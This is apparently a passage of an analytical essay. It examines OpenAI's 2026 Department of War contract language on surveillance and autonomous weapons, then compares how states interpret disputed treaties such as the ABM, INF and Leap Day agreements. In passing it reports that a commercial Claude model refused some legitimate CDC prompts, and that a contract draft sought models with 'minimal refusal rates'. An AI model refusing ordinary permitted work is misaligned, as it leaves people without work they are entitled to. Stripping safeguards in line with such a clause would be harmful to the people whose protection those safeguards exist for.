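OpenAI negotiated its deal in a few days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the deal had been "rushed". On 28 February the company published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a post with three "red lines" and two paragraphs of contract text. The text lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". It then sets limits that roughly match the red lines.

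| OpenAI's red line | Limit in the published clause | Condition attached to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | "As consistent with" the Fourth Amendment, surveillance statutes, an executive order and department directives |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" | Applies where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
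| No high-stakes automated decisions | The system may not "assume other high-stakes decisions" | Applies where the same authorities require a human to approve the decision |

Unlike the clauses, the red lines are unconditional bans. If the department stopped requiring human control of a particular weapon, the red line would still prohibit using OpenAI's models to direct it, but the clause, read on its own, might not.

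OpenAI relied on other protections to fill this gap. It would run the models only in the cloud, use its own "safety stack" (the software that screens and blocks requests), and involve staff with security clearances. For autonomous weapons, it relied mainly on the cloud-only rule, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. It also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any previous one for classified work, including Anthropic's. That comparison deserves caution because *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that OpenAI believed antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms.

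Critics soon noticed the word "private". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that the government can lawfully buy data from brokers, and that having AI analyse enough of it could amount to mass surveillance. Anthropic had tried to close this gap. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the military could use public information only for authorised national-security missions, which limits what the information can be used for but not how much of it can be used.

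On 2 March OpenAI added two sentences to its post. The first states that, consistent with applicable laws, the department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The second states that the department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said it had been assured that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, but it quoted no contract text for this.

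### What do the published words allow?

Tillipman examined the phrase "all lawful purposes" in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). She concluded that the February excerpt gave OpenAI no free-standing right to prohibit an otherwise lawful use, the right Anthropic had sought, but she thought the wording still had some meaning. OpenAI could not normally sue over a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but if its contract requires the Pentagon to respect those rights, a violation also breaches OpenAI's own agreement.

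Much then depends on what the law allows. OpenAI said that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract makes this explicit. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) replied that the legal authorities cited in the contract have rarely prevented large-scale surveillance. The government collected Americans' phone records nationwide for a decade under one provision of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and has gathered data on millions of people under the executive order that the contract cites. The NSA ran those programmes, so OpenAI's deal would not cover them if the exclusion of the NSA holds. But other parts of the military buy commercial data too, and no independent court has ruled on whether the purchases are legal.

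OpenAI and the Pentagon may not even agree on what the law now allows. When someone on X asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon acquire or analyse commercial data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* called this false, citing a declassified 2022 report on such collection and a letter in which the Pentagon said that lawyers at one of its agencies had approved the practice. If Mulligan's reply reflected OpenAI's view when it signed, both sides could have promised to obey the law while disagreeing about what it allowed. When asked, Altman said he was worried about a later dispute over what was legal.

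The word "intentionally" caused the most alarm. Laperruque cited bulk location data that US Special Operations Command bought from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the military acquired sensitive data on nearly a million Americans, and it could say it had not intentionally surveilled any of them. Tillipman also argued that unless the contract defines "domestic surveillance" to cover foreseeable side effects, or includes a procedure for handling them, compliance depends on how officials describe a task, and the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition".

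The term "surveillance" is also ambiguous. Laperruque explained that the government has long applied it to collecting data but not to searching data it already holds. Under that definition, asking a model to build a profile of an American from an existing database would not count as surveillance. However, he found it encouraging that the March text also covers the "use" of commercially acquired data. He could find no general definition of "tracking" or "monitoring" in the laws that text cites.

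The opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", could reinforce the ban or restrict it to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman favoured the second reading because the rest of the published text also defines its limits by laws that the Pentagon interprets. The emails with Anthropic give this reading some support. Michael wanted to replace "only as permitted under" with the looser "in accordance with", and OpenAI's surveillance clauses use "consistent with", which is similarly loose. OpenAI's clause on domestic law enforcement uses the stricter "except as permitted by", so the drafters had tighter wording available.

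The phrase "the Department understands" seems a lesser problem. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, pointed out that the drafters could have written that the limitation "prohibits" these things, and that a government lawyer could try to exploit the difference. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) But the phrase puts the Pentagon's reading on record, which would make it awkward for the department to argue for a narrower one later.

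OpenAI claimed that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so that a later change in the law could not loosen the limits. OpenAI's national security lead said that the company had intended this, but *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that contracts do not usually work this way. A contract can keep to one version of a law by citing it as in effect on a particular date, or include later changes by citing it as amended. Tillipman found one sign of the first approach in the excerpt, a reference to the 25 January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but did not consider it conclusive.

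That date is weaker still because it appears in a sentence about testing AI before deployment in autonomous systems. The sentence that restricts autonomous weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the names. OpenAI may have a clause that freezes all of these authorities, but it has not published one.

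### Who decides if they disagree?

Suppose OpenAI's software blocks a request that the Pentagon considers lawful. OpenAI said it retains "full discretion" over its safety stack, including the classifiers that monitor use. It could argue that the contract's permission for all lawful purposes is subject to "safety and oversight protocols", and that the stack is one of them. The Pentagon could reply that the contract entitles it to use the software for all lawful purposes, and that the same list includes "operational requirements". Tillipman wrote that the outcome depends on language nobody has published.

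She saw a hint of the department's view in Hegseth's memo, in which he told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Altman's remarks to his staff also suggest that OpenAI's discretion is limited. He told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". Still, if OpenAI describes the stack accurately, the company has more practical control than Anthropic had, because Anthropic could neither monitor nor block the department's use of Claude.

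If the government breached the agreement, OpenAI said, "As with any contract, we could terminate it". Tillipman explained that this is doubtful because, under an ordinary federal contract, a company in a dispute typically has to keep performing and seek money afterwards. The Pentagon can also buy technology through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the usual procurement rules and give a company whatever termination rights it negotiated. As of March, OpenAI had not disclosed which kind of contract it had.

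Even a clear right to terminate could be used only after the misuse had happened. Tillipman cited a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it, because commanders had come to depend on it so heavily.

### The records that The Intercept obtained

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and began reporting on the documents it obtained in September 2026. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* drew on more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, from the Pentagon's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each company signed a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the documents include later amendments.

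The records help identify the type of contract. They include an amended contract document, dated 27 February 2026, that covers OpenAI's work on classified networks. The Intercept presents it as an update to the 2025 prototype deal, and Tillipman's Washington Technology article classifies the 2025 deals as other transaction agreements. If the classified work is an amendment to one of these, OpenAI can terminate only on terms that it negotiated, and outsiders can learn little about those terms from the phrase "as with any contract".

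The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated contract labelled "P00003". The contract's list of deliverables includes testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003.

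The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. When its reporters asked whether the version with the refusal clause was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

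OpenAI and the Pentagon both issued denials about the clause, but the Pentagon's was narrower. Nate Evans, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said that the company had "never agreed" to such language. He said the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Jacob Bliss, for the Pentagon, said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Unlike Evans's statement, Bliss's would be true even if OpenAI had signed the clause on 6 February and replaced it on the 27th.

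The simplest explanation that fits Evans's account is that both sides signed a corrected P00003 and an official later released the wrong file. This is plausible, and his account is specific enough that the correct document could disprove it. But the government lawyer's first answer and the terms of the records request are evidence against it. The 6 February signatures show that the signers agreed to something called P00003, but not which text they signed.

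The 27 February version might have helped, since it has the same heading about Mission Models, but the Pentagon redacted everything beneath it. The Pentagon also redacted everything but the title of a section called "System Oversight", which may contain the terms on OpenAI's safeguards. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but this shows little because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts. By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon appeared to have released the executed text.

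It is also unclear what "minimal refusal rates" would have required. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that it probably meant "little or no safeguards". But a department might ask for few refusals merely to avoid disruption to ordinary work. The district court described how the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and how Anthropic worked to fix this. If Khlaaf is right, the clause would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance that it was not providing "guardrails off" models.

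### Checking a document's status

Rules for interpreting agreements, such as those states apply to treaties, are of little use until there is an agreed text. An outsider therefore has to find out whether each document is authentic, executed and complete, whether the parties later amended it, and whether another clause overrides it. The published items pass only some of these checks.

| Published item | What it proves | What only the full contract could show |
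|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's February excerpts | Roughly, and probably exactly, what some clauses contain | Definitions, exceptions and which clause prevails |
| The wording of 2 March | The text that OpenAI said the two sides had worked out | Whether they signed it, and in what form |
| The assurance about intelligence agencies | OpenAI's account of what the Pentagon told it | Whether any clause contains it |
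| P00003 with the refusal clause | The Pentagon sought models with "minimal refusal rates" | Whether the signed version kept the clause |
| The document of 6 February | Both sides agreed to a version of P00003 | Which version |
| The redacted text of 27 February | An amendment exists, with sections on Mission Models and oversight | What those sections require |
| The Amodei–Michael emails | What each side wanted from Anthropic's contract | Whether OpenAI obtained what Anthropic could not |

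A document is authentic if it comes from its apparent source and nobody has altered it. OpenAI's excerpts are probably authentic, because the Pentagon had the original and a strong reason to object if OpenAI invented limits on its powers. It had just punished Anthropic for demanding such limits. This reasoning is weaker for OpenAI's commentary on the excerpts, which the Pentagon could regard as the company's own opinion. P00003 came from the government's files, and neither side called it a forgery, though they disputed whether it was final.

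To show that a text was executed, an outsider needs signatures and something linking them to that exact text, such as page numbers, an attachment list or a matching date. P00003 lacks that link, and the March wording has no visible signatures. OpenAI wrote that the parties "worked together to add additional language", which suggests the change was complete. But Altman wrote that "We are going to amend our deal to add this language", in a post that Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reproduced. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the wording but not formally signed it. They may well have signed soon afterwards, but no signed copy is public.

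The excerpts are plainly incomplete. Mulligan promised a fuller explanation of the relevant terms but later wrote, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Secrecy rules may explain part of this, so OpenAI's silence alone is weak evidence. But a company defending a contract would normally quote the most reassuring parts, and when critics attacked the February text, OpenAI negotiated new wording instead of publishing an existing clause that answered them. Outsiders can reasonably infer that the original contract had no limit on surveillance much stronger than the published ones. In September Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflected all three red lines, which he described as flat bans. Either an unpublished clause is firmer than the published ones, or his summary made the terms sound stricter than they are.

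Amendments are easier to trace when each one has a number and a date. The contract changed at least once in February and perhaps again in March, so a true statement about one version can mislead readers about another, as Bliss's word "active" illustrates. When a spokesperson denies that a contract contains something, it helps to ask whether any earlier signed version did.

Even an authentic, signed and current clause can have little effect because of another clause elsewhere. Long contracts often state which part prevails in a conflict, and they may define an ordinary word in a way that changes an earlier promise. In OpenAI's contract, the important provisions would be any definition of "surveillance", any statement of whether the safety stack or "all lawful purposes" prevails, and the terms on disputes and termination. If the classified work runs through another company's platform, as Claude's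 did through the contractor Palantir's, some of these terms may be in a separate commercial agreement, which a request for the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI might not turn up.

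## How have states settled what a treaty requires when the parties disagree?

States have long disagreed about what their treaties require, usually without a court that could impose an answer on either side. In 1969 they codified the rules for interpreting treaties in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The convention does not govern companies' contracts or pledges, but it offers a well-tested order for weighing the kinds of evidence found in the AI disputes.

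### Which evidence comes first?

*Article 31 General rule of interpretation* requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith and give its words their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any agreement that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty. Interpreters also take account of the parties' later agreements, and of their later practice, but only if it shows that the parties agree on what the treaty means. One state therefore cannot change a treaty by acting as if it meant something else. A word has a special meaning if the parties intended it to.

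Article 32 of the Vienna Convention makes the negotiating record a supplementary means of interpretation, secondary to what Le Bouthillier (2011), in *The Vienna Conventions on the Law of Treaties*, describes as the primary means in article 31. Interpreters may use drafts and minutes to confirm a meaning they have already reached, but may use them to settle the meaning only if article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or produces an absurd or unreasonable result. This order makes sense because each delegation keeps its own notes, and a negotiator can say anything in a meeting without the other side accepting it. Aceris Law, a law firm, notes that articles 31 to 33 count as customary international law, so they apply even to countries that never ratified the convention, such as the United States.

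### When does a statement bind a state?

A court may have to decide whether a text creates an obligation before interpreting it. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has sometimes found binding promises where few people would expect them.

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France to stop its nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France did not appear in court, but in June 1974 its president's office announced that France would be "in a position" to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. Two days later France told New Zealand in a note that the coming tests would be the last of their type "in the normal course of events". In July the president told a press conference that he had made it clear this round would be the last. In October the defence minister said there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. When a questioner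 pointed out that he had left out "in the normal course of events", the minister confirmed that he had.

In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held that these statements, taken together, bound France. A public statement, spoken or written, binds a state that intends to be bound by it, even if nobody accepts the promise or gives anything in return. The judges looked for that intention in the words and the circumstances. They gave most weight to the president's statements, because he spoke for the state, and they noticed that the qualifier had disappeared. They also called for a narrow reading of statements that limit a state's freedom of action. Australia itself had denied receiving a commitment when its attorney-general told the Senate in September that the latest French statement fell "far short of an undertaking".

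Finding a promise suited the court because, as the commentary *Word Made Law* points out, it let the judges avoid deciding whether the tests were illegal, and a nuclear power might well have ignored a ruling against it. A chamber of the same court was stricter in 1986, in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's president had told an interviewer that he would accept a mediation commission's decision even if it put the frontier through his capital. The chamber found no binding promise, partly because the two countries could have signed an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one.

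A document's title and form matter little in deciding whether it is a binding agreement. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed minutes of a meeting in Doha about a territorial dispute between Qatar and Bahrain. The minutes reaffirmed earlier commitments and stated that, after May 1991, "the two parties" could submit the matter to the International Court of Justice. When Qatar did so alone, Bahrain replied that the minutes were only a record of talks. Its foreign minister said he had never thought he was signing a legally binding agreement.

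In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), Bahrain argued that minutes signed by its foreign minister were not a treaty because he had not intended to make one. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument by 15 votes to 1. The judges saw no need to ask what the minister had privately intended, since he had signed a text that listed commitments his government accepted. Bahrain also argued that Qatar's six-month delay in registering the minutes with the United Nations suggested that Qatar did not regard them as a treaty either. The court held that late registration does not affect an agreement's validity.

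That left the question of what "the two parties" meant. An earlier draft had allowed "either of the two parties" to go to court, but Bahrain had insisted on changing it. The International Court of Justice (1995) nevertheless began with the ordinary meaning of the Arabic phrase in its context, and turned to the drafting history only to confirm its reading. It decided, by 10 votes to 5, that Qatar could act alone, because the two countries had always been free to go to court together and the minutes would have achieved little by repeating that. Some of the dissenting judges thought the abandoned draft showed that Qatar could not act alone. But the new wording was still ambiguous, and the majority would not use the negotiating record to give it the meaning Bahrain wanted.

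### Two statements and no common text

On 29 February 2012 the United States and North Korea each announced the results of talks held in Beijing the week before. American officials called the result the Leap Day deal. Jeffrey Lewis's *Rockets and the Leap Day Deal* (2012), published on Arms Control Wonk, established that the negotiators had never drafted a joint text. Each government published its own account, the United States in the State Department's *US Statement on US-DPRK Bilateral Discussions* (2012) and North Korea in a statement the same day.

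| Subject | American statement | North Korean statement |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Moratorium on "long-range missile launches" | Moratorium on "long-range missile launches" |
| Nuclear work at Yongbyon | Moratorium on all nuclear activities, including uranium enrichment | Moratorium on uranium enrichment |
| International inspectors | Monitor enrichment and confirm that a reactor is disabled | Monitor enrichment |
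| Duration | Not stated | "While productive dialogues continue" |
| Food aid | 240,000 tons, once the two sides settle administrative details | 240,000 tons, which the United States "promised to offer" |

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *N.Korea Agrees to Nuclear, Missile and Uranium Enrichment Activity Moratoria* (2012) noted the same day that the statements differed in some details. When reporters asked State Department spokeswoman Victoria Nuland whether the two sides needed to clarify them, she answered, "We don't see any difference," but then made an exception for the reactor.

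The deal collapsed over the one term in the table that both sides had worded identically. On 16 March North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite in April. According to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korean Launch Plan Puts Deal at Risk* (2012), Nuland said American negotiators had made it clear "unequivocally" that any satellite launch would be a deal-breaker. North Korea said that a satellite launch was fundamentally different from a long-range missile launch, and that it had explained this in all three rounds of talks.

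Both accounts are probably true. As Lewis observed, telling the North Koreans something did not mean that they had agreed to it, and they could say the same about the Americans. Ford (2012) similarly concluded in *Unpacking the U.S.-DPRK Leap Day "Agreement"* that the parties may have agreed on the same words while meaning "entirely different things". Ford was a harsh critic of the Obama administration, but his best evidence was Resolution 1874, which the administration itself had pushed through the UN Security Council in 2009. The resolution banned "any launch using ballistic missile technology", which plainly covers satellite launches. The 2012 statement omitted that wording, and Lewis noticed that it also omitted the phrase "of any kind", which an earlier North Korean commitment had applied to missiles.

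The planned launch could hardly have surprised either side. North Korea had spent months publicising its right to explore space, and one of its officials had told the former American diplomat Evans Revere in December that a launch was coming. The launch would violate Resolution 1874 whatever the Leap Day deal meant. But the public evidence on whether North Korea broke the deal shows only that it knew how the Americans read the phrase. North Korea launched the rocket on 13 April, and it failed. The United States scrapped the food aid, as the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea threatens retaliation for scrapping of food aid* (2012) reported, and by 17 April North Korea was saying it was no longer bound, according to DW's *N Korea warns of retaliation* (2012).

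### One text with two readings

A joint text might have saved the Leap Day deal, but having one did not prevent a long dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 to limit defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither could strike first and escape retaliation. Article V, reproduced in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, bans each side from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems that are "sea-based, air-based, space-based, or mobile land-based". In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to research missile defences in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the two sides to develop and test systems that used new technology.

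The argument was about how Article V fits with two other passages. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Under Agreed Statement D, which the heads of both delegations initialled on the day of signing, the parties are to discuss "specific limitations" on future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, if anyone creates them.

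Supporters of the broad reading thought that "currently consisting of" restricted the treaty to the technology of 1972. They argued that Statement D would have been pointless if Article V already covered lasers. Supporters of the narrow reading replied that "currently" only introduced examples, and that Statement D served a separate purpose, which was to stop either side from putting lasers at the few fixed land sites where Article III allowed defences. *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) sets out both positions, which led to different results in only one important case.

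| Activity | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a space-based interceptor missile of the 1972 type | Banned | Banned |
| Testing a space-based laser | Banned | Allowed |
| Testing a laser at a fixed site on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deploying a laser | Needs a further agreement | Needs a further agreement |

Under the Vienna rules, Statement D is part of the treaty's context, because both parties agreed to it when they concluded the treaty. Its opening words slightly support the narrow reading, since they tie it to the obligation "not to deploy" systems "except as provided in Article III". The treaty's purpose supports that reading more strongly, because it would be odd to ban tests of an old-fashioned interceptor in space while allowing tests of a laser that might work better.

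The Reagan administration relied heavily on the classified negotiating record of the ABM Treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, found the broad reading "fully justified by the treaty text and its negotiating history". The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* agreed. De Tar drew on parts of the record that had since become public and concluded that both parties had meant to ban the testing of future systems as well. Outsiders have little reason to accept one side's summary of a record that only that side can read.

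Senator Sam Nunn relied instead on the ratification record, the explanations that the Nixon administration gave the Senate in 1972. Sofaer conceded that some officials had implied at the time that the narrow reading was correct. A Senate minority staff study, now in the CIA's *ABM Treaty Interpretation* file, listed this record among four main sources for interpreting a treaty but still favoured the broad reading. A government's explanations to its own legislature are good evidence of what it believed before it had a reason to change its mind, though they are less reliable evidence of what the two countries agreed.

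The United States and the Soviet Union had both followed the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty for about 15 years, and the Vienna rules put shared practice ahead of negotiating records. For most of that time, though, neither had a space-based laser ready to test, so restraint required them to give up little. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* quotes Reagan saying that, as SDI developed, his administration realised the narrow reading could "interfere with" what it was trying to do. This gives outsiders a reason to discount his reading, though he might still have been right about the law. The Soviet Union had an interest in the outcome too. The PIR Center's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2024), a Russian account, describes the two countries' views on missile defence as having changed "diametrically" in 20 years.

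No court ever ruled on which reading of the treaty was correct. Gerard Smith, the treaty's chief American negotiator, complained that the broad reading would gut it, and European allies objected too. The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* reports that within weeks Secretary of State George Shultz announced a compromise, calling the broad reading justified but saying the United States would keep to the narrow one. This promise affected what the Pentagon did. Nitze recorded in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that the Pentagon had designed its next experiment in orbit to fit the narrow reading. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

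According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Paul Nitze and John Rhinelander, who had helped negotiate the treaty, agreed that the public debate was missing the real issue, which was what counted as a "component". It was unclear, for example, whether a sensor on a satellite was one. Nitze and the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had discussed resolving this by listing the new technologies and setting a measurable threshold for each. The treaty already did this for radars, with a limit of three million on power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres. A device below its threshold would not be a component, whichever reading of the treaty was correct.

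### A clear rule with contested facts

Parties can still dispute compliance with a measurable limit if one side can hide what it is doing. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Russia, which inherited the treaty, accepted that limit, but the United States accused it of building a missile, the 9M729, with a range the treaty banned.

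The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) explains that the treaty allowed a country to test longer-range missiles from a fixed launcher on land if it did not intend to base them on the ground. Russia allegedly exploited this exception. Coats said in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty Violation* that Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either set of tests could look lawful on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

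From 2013, American officials repeatedly raised concerns with Russia about its compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), they gave Russia the names of the companies involved, the coordinates of the missile tests and Russia's own designation for the launcher's chassis. They did not publish tracking data from the flights, probably to avoid revealing how they had collected it. Russia denied any violation. In November 2016 the treaty's Special Verification Commission met to discuss both sides' complaints but, according to the report, made no progress.

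In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply with the INF Treaty. The Moscow Times' *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty* (2018) reports that the United States would have accepted scrapping the missile or its launcher, or a verifiable change to the missile's range. Russia instead showed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign officials and journalists in January, and said the missile's range was 480 km. Displaying a missile proves little about its range, which depends on its fuel and engine. The general who led the briefing went further, saying that every test of a surface-to-surface missile at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed within the treaty's limit, apart from tests of intercontinental missiles.

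*Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), an analysis on the site russianforces.org, noted that this claim mattered because it directly contradicted the American account of the fixed-launcher tests. The United States now had to say exactly where Russia was wrong, since the two accounts could not both be true under any reading of the treaty. Outsiders had some reason to believe the Americans, because administrations of both parties had reached the same finding and NATO allies, some with their own intelligence, had endorsed it. But nobody without access to flight data could check the finding. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

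### What did the machinery do?

The United States and the Soviet Union expected such disputes and set up ways to handle them. One was simply careful record-keeping. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) reproduces the understandings that accompanied the ABM Treaty, sorted by how far the other side had accepted them. Both delegations initialled the agreed statements. The common understandings record exchanges in the talks. In January 1972, for example, the Americans asked whether the Soviets shared their interpretation of the ban on mobile systems, and in April the Soviets said there was "a general common understanding". The unilateral statements are explanations by the American delegation alone. They include a long definition of when a missile or radar has been "tested in an ABM mode", so a reader can see that the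 Soviets had not accepted that definition. A press release about the Leap Day talks could have used a paragraph to distinguish in the same way between what both sides had accepted and what only one side had said.

The parties also had ways to check the facts. Each side watched the other with satellites, and under the INF Treaty they exchanged data on their missiles and inspected each other's sites. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the banned SS-20 missile was externally identical to the permitted SS-25 and differed only in carrying three warheads instead of one. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because three warheads give off a different pattern from one. INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified, so there were none when Russia later tested the 9M729 missile.

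The United States and the Soviet Union took questions about the ABM Treaty to the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private. Each country had one delegation, so neither could outvote the other. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)* notes that questions about future technologies under Statement D were to go to the commission. The commission could clarify a term or draft a new understanding, but it could not declare either country in breach.

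A dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia shows the limits of the Standing Consultative Commission, where the Americans and Soviets discussed compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. American satellites found the radar in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, but Agreed Statement F exempted radars for tracking objects in space, and the Soviets said this was one. Satellite images established where the radar was and which way it faced, but the Soviets still disputed its purpose. The Americans raised it in the commission for years without success. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

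The commission was more useful when both governments wanted an answer. In the 1990s they needed to distinguish banned missile defences from permitted defences against shorter-range missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the treaty drew no precise line between the two. A joint presidential statement in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997) specified that target missiles in tests of the permitted systems would fly no faster than 5 km a second and no farther than 3,500 km. The two sides also promised to exchange detailed information on their plans every year. The resulting agreements never entered into force, but they replaced a disputed definition with limits that each side could measure.

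### Seeing a violation and calling it one

States use satellites and inspectors for verification, which means gathering evidence about whether a party is keeping a commitment. Deciding that a party has broken it is a compliance judgement, which also requires interpreting the text and usually a political decision. In the ABM dispute, for example, complete knowledge of every American test would not have settled whether the treaty allowed those tests. The United States publishes its compliance judgements in an annual State Department report. *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*, from the Arms Control Association, describes the report that repeated the American finding on the 9M729. No neutral body had to approve that finding.

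American officials have also disagreed about how good verification has to be. The Nixon administration asked for "adequate" verification, meaning the ability to identify cheating large enough to pose a significant risk, and early enough to respond. Reagan's officials considered that too lenient and demanded "effective" verification, which Nitze defined to the Senate in 1988 as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of it. The two definitions are nearly the same, but in practice the demand for "effective" verification became the argument for putting inspectors on Soviet soil.

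Neither standard requires detecting every violation. If five extra missiles would change nothing and fifty would be dangerous, a system that misses the five but reliably finds the fifty in time is good enough. Both standards assume that the country that detects a violation can do something about it. The United States says it detected the 9M729, but it complained for six years without persuading Russia to give the missile up.

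### How far does the comparison with AI go?

The way treaty law ranks evidence also works well for AI commitments. Britain's testing through an interface counts as shared practice because both sides went along with it, so it deserves more weight than either side's later account of "early or priority access". A refusal by one company in 2026 is much weaker evidence of what the promise means, because it is the conduct of only one side.

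In the Qatar case, the International Court of Justice restated a rule that it cannot take account of concessions offered in negotiations that ended without agreement. Otherwise, parties would be reluctant to suggest compromises. The emails between Amodei and Michael come from such negotiations, so it would be wrong to treat an offer in them as a promise by Anthropic or the Pentagon.

The Leap Day deal suggests testing any AI commitment by finding the hard case that both sides already knew about and checking whether the text mentions it. In the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, that case was the bulk analysis of commercial data. OpenAI's March wording mentioned such data, which its February excerpts had not. This is an improvement, though the word "intentionally" leaves room for argument. The ABM record helps classify these commitments. If both sides signed the March wording, it resembles an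 agreed statement. OpenAI's report that the NSA will not use its services is closer to a unilateral statement, because no contract text supports it.

*Nuclear Tests* concerns promises made by states. Whether national law enforces a company's promise, such as one its chief executive makes in public, is a different question. Even by analogy, the case would not help much with the Bletchley pledge, because the companies published no clear undertaking and a prime minister cannot supply their intention to be bound. Clifford also told MPs that the agreement was non-binding.

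Reciprocity discourages states from reading a treaty loosely, but it does less to discourage AI developers from reading their promises to governments that way. If the United States had tested lasers in space under the broad reading of the ABM Treaty, the Soviet Union could have done the same. When a developer reads its own safety promise loosely, the government doesn't gain a matching freedom that it wants. Developers that make the same pledge to one another are in a position more like that of treaty parties, but they would still need some way to monitor each other.

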